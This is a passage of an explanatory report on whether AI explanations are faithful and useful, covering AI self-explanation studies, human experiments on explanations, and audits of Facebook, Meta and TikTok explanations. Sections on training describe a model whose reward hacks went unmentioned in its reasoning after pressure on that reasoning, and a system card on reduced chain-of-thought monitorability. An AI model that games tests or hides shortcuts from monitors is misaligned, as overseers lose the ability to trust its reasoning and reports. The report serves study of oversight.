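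To test whether any sensible explanation might help, whoever wrote it, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. In all five families, observer models predicted significantly better with the models' own explanations, even though the substitutes came from state-of-the-art models. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave their job but gave different reasons. All five observer models predicted correctly with the model's own explanation and incorrectly with the substitute.

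This is the strongest evidence here that models' accounts of themselves contain information about how they decide. But it concerns averages, so any one explanation could still be misleading. The observers were also language models, which may use explanations differently from people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people made the predictions. Explanations helped them when they stated a criterion the model actually applied, but persuasive explanations without such a criterion could distract them.

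Models do much worse when they have to be exact. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports on models asked to explain their answers with counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would change the answer. On a set of house-price questions, only 21.44 per cent of the changes proposed by the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 would have changed its answer. This rose only to 23.34 per cent with a six-step plan that had the model consider several candidates and predict its own response to each. The paper suggests, plausibly, that this is because training rewards models for knowing about the outside world and answering correctly, but never for predicting how they would behave in a separate conversation.

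The two results are less contradictory than they look. An explanation can correctly identify income as important, and so improve an observer's predictions, while being wrong about how much income is enough, which is what the refused applicant needs to know. If the model's explanation gives £45,000 as enough, the bank should run an application with that income through the model before it sends her the letter. This check takes very little work and does not depend on the model describing its own reasoning accurately.

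### How training can separate the text from the behaviour

A developer can unintentionally make a model's reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 result that a standard form of reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a more striking case. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It tracked signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions and mentions of them in its reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", earns a good grade without properly doing the task, as when a program passes its tests but does nothing else.

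| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61 per cent |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26 per cent |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the solutions were getting worse. The 61 per cent fall was in the frequency of certain terms, and the number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly may have fallen much less. If the number of shortcuts had risen from 100 to 126, in line with the features of the solutions, the number mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, or only 10 per cent.

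In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the terms appeared about as often as before. This is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the change. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a production model, but the result is a good reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Training models to write more acceptable explanations may also improve the wording without changing what the models do.

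### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Developers now publish some measurements of their own models' reasoning, usually in a system card, which is released with a new model and describes its tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is how well a reader can infer what a model did from its reasoning. It is similar to faithfulness, but faithful reasoning can still be too short to answer the reader's question.

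OpenAI had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read Astra's reasoning and answer questions about it. In cue tests, Sol had to detect whether a planted change had influenced the answer. For problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, it had to identify the steps Astra had taken. In the remaining tasks, it had to predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheated its tests.

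The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of influenced answers that a reader detects by the share of uninfluenced answers that the reader correctly identifies as uninfluenced. A reader whose shares are 80 and 90 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A reader who reports an influence every time scores 1 × 0 = 0, because they misjudge every uninfluenced answer.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter reasoning texts that omit or weaken the evidence a reader needs, including more that are empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but not on every test. On health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Turpin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 in far less capable models.

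Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did. Readers who saw only Astra's outputs and actions also scored higher on the tests overall, although OpenAI attributes some of that gain to flaws in the tests. So the reasoning is not always more informative than the answer, and a company that tests only one can't assume the other is equally faithful.

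Part of the decline may come from Astra's greater ability. OpenAI found that it could do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so the reasoning it does write can leave more out. Astra is also better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like, which makes the text less trustworthy as evidence. OpenAI is still investigating why, and is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training. If so, the kind of pressure in Google's small run is not the explanation.

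OpenAI released Astra anyway, saying it was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety and security restrictions. The company deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result in such detail, but the result comes from its own tests, with its own model as the reader.

### An audit of three developers' disclosures

Davies and Bearman examined how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about their models' reasoning. Their audit, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in November 2026, covers system cards and research up to mid-October. They rated 21 candidate indicators from 1 to 5 on five criteria: how informative the indicator is, whether a method exists to measure it, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely developers are to agree to publish it. They then chose an indicator for each of five conditions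 they consider necessary for the reasoning to help someone oversee a model.

| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Rating out of 25 | Disclosure by the three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access | The full reasoning and relevant facts about the model's design, to qualified third parties | 22 for the reasoning, 17 for the design | Partial for all three |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4 | 18 | Partial for all three |
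| Faithfulness | Results of cue, alteration and paraphrasing tests, before and after the later stages of training | 19 or 20 for each test | Partial for all three |
| Detection | The share of harmful actions that a monitoring system misses | 19 | Partial for all three |
| Uplift | How much better monitoring works with the reasoning than without it | 16 | Full for all three |

No developer fully reports all five indicators. Davies and Bearman add that each indicator has been reported by at least one developer, and conclude that reporting all five is feasible. Their claim about existing reports holds only if partial reports count, because uplift is the only indicator that any developer discloses in full. Uplift is also one of the harder indicators to check, rated 2 out of 5 for outside verification.

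The "partial" mark covers very different amounts of disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish evaluations of faithfulness, though they measure it differently. Google DeepMind does not report faithfulness systematically in its safety reports, but gets the same mark because it has studied the subject in separate research. Even the full marks for uplift are not comparable, because the companies use different tasks, conditions and metrics. A customer could not use this audit to decide which of the three models gives the most faithful reasoning.

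Davies and Bearman rated the framework's indicators themselves. In the original version, from July 2026, one of them assigned the ratings and the other reviewed them. They asked roughly ten researchers, some of them at AI companies, whether the top ratings seemed reasonable, but nobody rated the indicators independently, so there is no measure of agreement between raters. They defined only the ends of the scale, 1 and 5, and left the middle to judgement. Some choices were close, with naturalness tying with a measure of how much the reasoning covers and detection beating a count of real incidents by one point. Davies and Bearman acknowledge these weaknesses and call the precise rankings indicative. They also want someone to repeat the audit with deeper access, because this one relies largely on what the companies report about themselves.

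The faithfulness indicator is still a good template for a buyer. Davies and Bearman ask for the full set of results rather than a single score, because each test detects a different failure. They leave the choice of tests to the developer, so that companies can adopt better methods and have less opportunity to optimise for a known test. This will make the results harder to compare. A regulator that cared more about comparison could fix a small set of cues and a classifier, and replace them from time to time.

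Naturalness and faithfulness matter to a refused applicant as well as to a safety team. Detection and uplift concern catching dangerous behaviour, so a developer could score well on both without giving any user a better explanation.

### Who can read the reasoning

Most people can't run any of these tests on the full text because companies don't show it to them.

| Reader | What the reader can typically see |
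|---|---|
| Ordinary users of closed models | A summary of the reasoning, or only the answer |
| Developers who pay to build on closed models | Usually a summary, although practice has changed from model to model |
| Selected outside evaluators | Sometimes the full text, for a limited time and on agreed terms |
| Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model | The full text |

Paying for a model does not guarantee access to its full reasoning. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, the full reasoning had been one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's main attractions because developers used it to trace the source of wrong answers. After Google removed it, they had to work from summaries. One user in *Massive Regression* complained that these amounted to variations on "I am completing this task".

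Evaluators see more of a model's reasoning than users do, but not always enough. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. It had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared some results with the older GPT-5.5. In a pilot risk assessment by METR, the participating developers shared the full reasoning of internal models under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may give evaluators the full reasoning text where that is proportionate to a specific purpose.

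The companies withhold the text mainly because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer. Both are reasonable objections to publishing everything, but neither rules out giving a few evaluators access under a confidentiality agreement, as Davies and Bearman propose. Google's experiment suggests another reason for some secrecy. A company that shows customers the full reasoning will be tempted to train the model to write more presentable reasoning, which could make the text less faithful.

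A summary can also omit information from the full text. In the loan example, the reasoning mentioned the manager's influence in six of the 30 changed decisions. If the summaries included this in only half of those cases, a reader would learn of it in three of the 30, or 10 per cent. A developer's faithfulness score for the full text would not measure this loss, so a company that shows customers summaries should test the summaries as well.

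A bank that rents a closed model can test whether the model's reasoning summaries disclose what influenced its decisions. It can add cues to a sample of old applications, count the decisions that change, and check how often the summaries for those decisions mention the cue. The bank doesn't need the model's full reasoning or the developer's permission to look inside the model. A refused applicant can't run this test, and she sees the summary only if the bank passes it on.

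## Studies of whether people understand and can use explanations

An applicant can misread a faithful explanation of why she was refused. Researchers can't tell whether she has by examining the letter or the model, so they have to give explanations to people and record what those people do with them.

Most researchers don't test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, of which only 128 (0.7 per cent) reported a study with people. Many of those papers probably don't propose a way of explaining anything, so the figure may understate how often explanation methods are tested. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites two surveys in which about a fifth of explanation methods had been tested on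 users.

### What researchers measure

| Measure | What a participant does in the loan case | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Guesses what the model will decide about a new application | Share of correct guesses, or distance from the model's output |
| Error detection | Decides a case on which the model gives wrong advice | Share of wrong advice that the participant overrules |
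| Choice of a change | Picks the change that would have got the applicant the loan | Whether the model approves the changed application |
| Reliance | Answers, sees the model's advice and answers again | How far the answer moves towards the advice |
| Time | Does any of these tasks | Seconds per decision |
| Satisfaction | Rates the explanation, usually from 1 to 5 | Average rating |

Testers need to compare participants' scores with the score expected from guessing. For the refused applicant, who needed 80 points, a tester could offer participants three changes: clearing the missed payment (60 points), earning £40,000 (70) or earning £45,000 (80). Only the last would work, and people who guess will pick it a third of the time. If 40 per cent of participants got it right, they would have learned very little from the explanation.

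Understanding an explanation differs from understanding the model. An applicant may understand the sentence about £45,000 but not know how the model would treat someone with two missed payments. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) distinguishes between these two kinds of understanding. Its list of measures cites 27 studies for how useful people found an explanation and only two for reliance.

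### Why satisfaction needs a separate score

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used a task that anyone can attempt. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a stated share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer, and a quarter of its recommendations were wrong. Sixty-five people also saw explanations. For half the photographs, the AI listed the main ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half it showed four meals it had classed as similar.

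| Result | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Participants also preferred the ingredient list and found it more helpful, and they rated their own understanding about equally with both. A company that collected only ratings would have chosen the list, even though it made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the list took more effort to think through, so people relied on the recommendation instead.

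Explanations helped a little overall. People who saw them got 74 per cent of answers right, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw only recommendations and 46 per cent for those without any AI. But the two comparison groups had fewer than 20 people each, and anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 75 per cent.

Asking people to predict the AI's answers would have missed the problem too. When 183 other participants did this, they scored 64 per cent with either kind of explanation, and this time they put more trust in the AI that showed similar meals. Predicting the AI's answers forces people to study the explanation, which they can ignore when making their own decisions.

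### Simple and transparent models

A readable model avoids many of the disputes about post-hoc explanations, but people still have to use what they see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two facts about each apartment (its floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone got the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

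In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden, although the experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of $50,000. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

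The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers then calculated the weight of advice:

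weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The weights were about the same for the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

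The fourth experiment, with 800 people, helps explain why. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model, but it made no significant difference among participants who were warned that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was. This fits the results for the eight-fact formula, which carried the most information and led to the worst predictions in the first two experiments. A bank could apply the finding cheaply by flagging unusual applications and having its loan officers form a view of the file before seeing the score.

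### Explanations and wrong advice

Many early studies found that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) points out that in nearly all of them, including one on loan defaults, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people using it. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the AI would therefore also have raised their accuracy.

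The studies, which involved 1,626 people, used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On beer reviews, people alone got 82 per cent right and the AI alone got 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence got 89 per cent right, and those who also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words, got 88 per cent.

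That flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

Later research has mostly found similarly modest benefits. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given the advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The analysis covers only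 tasks with a fixed set of answers, which would include approving or refusing a loan.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), fluent explanations written by language models made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. People's acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as their acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more. The time they took for each decision also varied widely. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reviews evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not judge what it says, which is a likely cause of the increased reliance. It recommends making users stop to answer a question, such as why the advice might be wrong.

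A bad explanation can do harm even when the advice is good. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style. Some received correct advice with incorrect explanations. They did worse during the task, and again when they later classified buildings alone, because they had learned the wrong rules. The explanations were wrong about architecture, which is different from being unfaithful to the model. But a loan officer who reads bad explanations for good decisions every day could learn wrong rules in the same way.

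Some results are more encouraging. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could delegate prediction tasks to an AI. Those who had received an explanation of its general logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. Spitzer and colleagues also review a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made the advice easier to check. Many of the disappointing results elsewhere may be due to explanations that didn't do this. A loan officer can check an explanation in seconds if it points to the line in the file that records a missed payment, but can't check a polished paragraph about the applicant's "overall risk profile".

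Counterfactual explanations have produced mixed results. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people relied significantly more on an AI when its counterfactuals gave a range of values, but not when they gave a single value. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid important facts about the case, because nearly everyone then followed the AI most of the time. Greater reliance is an improvement only when the AI is reliable.

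### What users make of "Why am I seeing this?"

Large platforms offer short explanations of why a post or advertisement appeared in someone's feed. In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) tested how people perceive these explanations in an experiment that used described scenarios (vignettes) instead of participants' own feeds. The 120 participants rated explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X for clarity, trust and several other qualities.

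People who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work.

These ratings don't measure whether anyone understood the texts. The more knowledgeable users may have understood more, or may just have been more comfortable with the vocabulary. The ratings also don't measure whether the texts are accurate, which outsiders have to test on the platforms themselves. Still, the result is a reason to choose samples carefully, because a platform that tests its explanations on its own staff will probably get flattering scores.

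*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) similarly reports that language-model explanations of charts from explainable-AI tools raised self-rated understanding in all seven scenarios and trust in six. Trust rose more among frequent users of AI. The Buçinca experiment is a reason not to treat either rating as evidence of better decisions.

### What legal experts found missing

State and colleagues asked experts in European data protection law to judge explanations of a loan refusal by a fictional bank. They approached about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of what influenced the model's decisions in general, plus two of three explanations of the individual refusal: another SHAP chart, a set of counterfactuals from DiCE, and the output of LORE, which gives a rule behind the decision and a similar rule that would have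 reversed it.

| Explanation | Main objections |
|---|---|
| General SHAP chart | Contains nothing about the customer's own case and gives little help in building a challenge |
| Individual SHAP chart | Is hard to read and gives too little detail about the individual facts |
| DiCE counterfactuals | Do not show how the method chose its examples, and do not help to assess discrimination |
| LORE rules | Do not show what any change other than the suggested one would do |

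The experts themselves had trouble with the material, and one excused their confusion by saying "but I am a lawyer". They tended to prefer explanations of the individual case to general ones, though some wanted both. They asked for plain text alongside charts, and one suggested layered explanations, so that a reader could start with a short version and click for more.

Some also wanted a justification. A letter that cites low income explains the refusal, but a justification would also show why it is lawful and sensible for the bank to count income that way. SHAP, DiCE and LORE can't supply this because they describe only the model's behaviour.

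State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the law. The experts judged compliance largely by whether customers could use the explanation to exercise their rights. A small majority thought the DiCE counterfactuals would help a customer contest the bank's decision, but the experts considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Their answers hardly changed when the bank had refused a customer by mistake.

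Only four to nine people judged each method, so the study can identify objections but not how common they are. Most of the experts were academics from State and colleagues' own network, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their questions were leading.

### Who takes part, and what is at stake

These experiments rarely study people whom an AI system has refused something. Buçinca, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Bansal and their colleagues all recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correctly judged review, plus a bonus for high scores. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy. A refused applicant has far more reason to read carefully, but she may be upset and gets no practice rounds, so her understanding could be better or worse than that of these participants.

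Most participants also have the wrong role for her purposes. They make decisions with an AI's help, as a loan officer does, while the applicant has to work out whether to appeal and what to change. Results on reliance are useful for judging whether the bank's staff provide a real check on the model, but much less useful for judging her letter.

The explanations in experiments are often better than those people would receive in practice. Bansal and colleagues wrote some of theirs by hand, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave detailed instructions and checked that people had followed them, and the fictional bank in the legal study was assumed to be truthful.

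Measuring people's preferences can change them. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud during the meal task, eight preferred the explanations with similar meals, the opposite of the majority view in the main experiment. Talking probably made them think harder about the explanations than most people would when reading a letter from their bank.

### A comprehension test as a compliance measure

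A regulator could turn these methods into a standard test. It would remove the personal details from a sample of a bank's real refusal letters and show the letters to people who resemble the bank's customers. Participants would predict the model's decisions on altered applications, try to choose a change that would get the loan approved, and look for an error planted in the file. A comparison group would do the same tasks after being told only that the bank had refused the loan. The bank's score would be the difference between the two groups' results.

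The main attraction of such a test is that vague letters would fail it. A statement that income was "an important factor" doesn't help anyone choose between £40,000 and £45,000. European data protection law already requires information to be intelligible, and a test would give regulators a firmer basis for judging this than their own reading of a letter. The test need not be expensive. Paying 200 participants $2.50 each, the rate Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid in their first experiment, would cost $500, plus staff time.

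Small tests are imprecise, however. With 100 people in each group and about half of them answering correctly, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points. A bank could also write its letters around the expected questions, or choose participants who know a lot about credit. The meal experiments also show that two explanations can do equally well on a prediction test but differ sharply when people have to catch a mistake.

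State and colleagues also object that no single format suits every case. They fear a repeat of cookie pop-ups, which were meant to give people control over their privacy but ended up steering their choices. This is a strong argument against prescribing the letter but a weaker one against prescribing the test, because a regulator could set the tasks and recruit the participants while leaving the bank free to use text, charts or a conversation with its staff.

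The test would be better at identifying bad letters than at confirming good ones. If people who read a bank's letters do no better than people who received no reasons, the bank has a problem, even if its satisfaction ratings are high. A good score would be weaker evidence, because a clear letter can still give the wrong reasons. The regulator would therefore have to mark the answers against the real model's decisions rather than the letter.

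## Outside tests of the explanations that platforms show

Outsiders can't rerun a platform's software to check whether its explanations of why users see particular posts and advertisements are true, whereas a bank can rerun its own loan model. Researchers instead create the true cause themselves and compare it with the cause the platform displays.

Researchers can test a platform's explanations from outside by buying an advertisement and choosing who should see it. They can then compare the targeting they chose with the explanation the platform gives users. They can also run a sock-puppet account, an automated test account whose behaviour they control and record. If the account has never posted a comment, any explanation that cites its comments is false. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) used such accounts to study YouTube's controls.

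### Correct and complete explanations

Suppose a lender targets a Facebook advertisement at people who are interested in football and have recently moved house. An explanation is correct if the lender used every reason it gives, and complete if it gives all the reasons that apply to the person reading it. "You are interested in football" is correct but incomplete. "You are over 50" is incorrect, because the lender did not choose people by age.

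These definitions follow Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), who added a category for hedged statements. Facebook's explanations usually gave one definite reason and then a sentence beginning "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad". *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* calls an explanation misleading if the definite reason is true but a possible reason is false.

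A few tests can be enough to show that a platform's explanations are sometimes wrong, because this takes only one clear counterexample, but no amount of testing can prove that they are always right.

### Facebook's explanations in 2018

Andreou and colleagues asked 35 volunteers, mostly co-workers and relatives, to install a browser extension that saved the ads they saw on Facebook and the explanation for each. The extension collected 26,173 ads. The researchers could not check most of the explanations because other advertisers' targeting choices were secret, so they launched 135 campaigns of their own, aimed at the volunteers.

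Reaching so few people was difficult. The researchers typically bid €25 per thousand views, although Facebook suggested €7 or €8. They also uploaded lists of contact details that mixed the volunteers with thousands of strangers, because campaigns with an audience of fewer than 20 often failed. The ads promoted holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, and each was worded differently so that the researchers could match an explanation to its campaign. Ninety-six campaigns reached at least one volunteer, and the researchers collected 254 explanations from 14 people.

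| What the researchers asked for | Campaigns | What Facebook's explanations showed |
|---|---|---|
| People with two given attributes | 51 | One attribute |
| People with three given attributes | 28 | One attribute |
| People without a given attribute | 3 | Nothing about the exclusion |
| People with an attribute supplied by a data broker | 3 | The broker's name but not the attribute |
| No particular location | 65 | The user's own location, as a possible reason |

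Some campaigns tested several of these things at once. Everyone who saw the ads in the first two rows had all the attributes, so Facebook left out at least half of the advertiser's criteria every time.

When an ad's targeting criteria were of the same kind, such as two interests, Facebook showed the more common one in all 52 explanations that the researchers collected. For an ad aimed at people interested in both video games and photography, Facebook cited video games, an interest it attributed to 915 million users, compared with 659 million for photography. The more common criterion is usually less informative because it narrows the audience less. When the criteria were of different kinds, Facebook chose demographic facts over interests, and interests over behaviour.

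Andreou and colleagues warn that an advertiser could exploit this. A lender targeting people interested in debt advice could also require an interest in football, and Facebook would probably show those people a true explanation that mentioned only football. A bank that picks the most convenient of several true reasons for a refusal has the same advantage, but here Facebook would write the explanation for the lender.

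The 65 campaigns that did not specify a location produced misleading explanations. Facebook told each user that the advertiser might want to reach people who lived where that user was. The researchers do not believe Facebook did this deliberately.

Facebook also had a page listing the attributes it had inferred about each user. Of 9,929 explanations for inferred interests, 97 per cent were too vague to act on, for example because they referred to a related page the user had liked but did not name the page. The researchers also found 205 attributes, across 24 people, that appeared in ad explanations but never on the page of inferred attributes.

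Even the controlled campaigns tested only part of the process. Whether someone sees an ad also depends on an auction, and the researchers could not observe competing advertisers' bids. "Complete" in this study therefore refers only to what the advertiser chose.

### Meta under AI-driven targeting

The 2018 results are out of date. Meta, Facebook's owner, has since removed thousands of targeting categories and encourages advertisers to let an AI system, Advantage+, find their audience. It uses people's browsing, their past responses to ads and the behaviour of similar users. An advertiser who relies on it may supply no interests or other detailed criteria for Meta to display in its explanations.

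Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 ads from 201 Facebook users in three rounds, about a week apart. They classed an explanation as generic if it gave only broad traits that the advertiser targeted, such as country, age, language and gender. Among ads for local products and services, such as property listings and nearby events, 67 per cent had only a generic explanation, 17 per cent had one that cited an interest, and 16 per cent had one that cited the user's activity.

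This is weaker evidence than the controlled campaigns, because Castleman and Korolova did not place the ads and could not know the true targeting. A local business may have asked for adults anywhere in the United States and left Meta's system to find the ones nearby. In that case, the explanation is correct about the advertiser's choice but omits the system's selection of nearby people. Castleman and Korolova think AI targeting is a likely cause, but Meta does not disclose which ads use it.

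The researchers also tested Facebook's "See less" setting. Facebook promises that users who apply it to a topic "won't get as many ads about that topic". The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to use it for either parenting or weight control, then scored every ad as related, somewhat related (counted as half) or unrelated.

| Topic and group | Related ads before | Related ads at the end |
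|---|---|---|
| Parenting, used "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, did not use it | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, used "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, did not use it | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective. But the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, since both differences were in the direction Meta promises and each person contributed at most 22 ads. The researchers had also asked participants who saw no related ads to visit the websites of relevant companies, which may explain why weight-control ads increased in both groups. Still, people who had asked to see less of a topic kept getting ads about it, mostly with generic explanations that didn't show what else they could change.

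### TikTok's "Why this video"

TikTok explains ordinary videos as well as ads. Its main page, the For You feed, shows videos that an algorithm picks for each user. The "Share" menu on a video may include a "Why this video" option, which opens a short list of reasons. RouteNote's *How to see why a video is being recommended to you* describes the main types: what the user has watched, liked, shared, commented on or searched for, which accounts they follow, and what people have recently posted in their region. Social Media Today notes that TikTok tells users only that the reasons "may include" these.

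A journalist at dot.LA tried the feature over the Christmas holidays. TikTok said it showed them a sangria recipe because they had shared similar videos and because the video was popular in their country. The first reason was plausible, since the journalist did send recipes to friends. But few people could remember every video they have liked or shared.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used records rather than memory to test TikTok's explanations. They ran automated accounts that behaved in fixed ways. Some liked videos, some shared them, some followed other accounts, and some did none of these. The researchers saved the recommended videos and any explanations TikTok gave, then compared each explanation with the video's details and the account's actual behaviour.

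Many of TikTok's explanations were incompatible with what the accounts had done. One account had never posted a comment, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended.

The user had not commented on any video, so the statement is false however broadly TikTok defines "similar". The words "may include" do not excuse the error, because they leave open only whether commenting affected the recommendation, not whether the user commented.

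The 34 per cent covers only one false reason given to one kind of account, so it is not TikTok's overall error rate. The same reason could be true for someone who comments often. The error rate for this account could also be higher, because TikTok may have given it other false reasons.

An explanation can match an account's activity and still name the wrong cause. For example, TikTok might cite an account's likes on cooking videos when the real cause was how long the account watched. Completeness is even harder to measure, because nobody outside TikTok has a full list of causes. Mousavi and colleagues showed that some reasons were too general to help. TikTok always included reasons such as "This video is popular in your country", which would apply equally to other users in that country.

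### Whether "Not Interested" works

When a platform gives users a button to control their feed, it also claims that pressing the button will change the feed in a certain way. Researchers can test this directly by pressing the button on some accounts and not on others.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button in the mobile app. Their main innovation was to clone accounts. They recorded the data one account sent to TikTok as it watched videos, then sent matching data from new accounts, which gave several accounts the same viewing history. In a check, TikTok offered four clones about as many cooking videos as it offered the original account, and far more than it offered fresh accounts.

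The experiment had three phases of 200 videos each. The researchers ran it five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting.

1. An account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on the topic that appeared in its feed.
2. Clones of that account tried to get rid of the topic. Some skipped the videos, while others watched them and then marked them "Not Interested".
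3. Half of these clones carried on as before. The other half started watching the topic again.

A language model classified each video as on or off the topic. Its labels matched those of a majority of four human raters in about 94 to 96 per cent of cases, but it missed about a fifth of cooking videos.

In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them and 4.75 per cent for accounts that used the button. The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history. The results of the main experiment were more mixed.

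| Result | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed after watching the topic | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share for an account that skipped everything | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which the button worked better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic came back after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic came back after using the button | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

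A topic "came back" if the account that resumed watching got significantly more of it than the account that kept rejecting it. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026), an article from the researchers' university, reports that unwanted topics may reappear within minutes once a user stops pressing the button. That makes the result sound worse than it was, because the accounts in the third phase also watched every video on the topic, which TikTok could reasonably treat as a change of mind.

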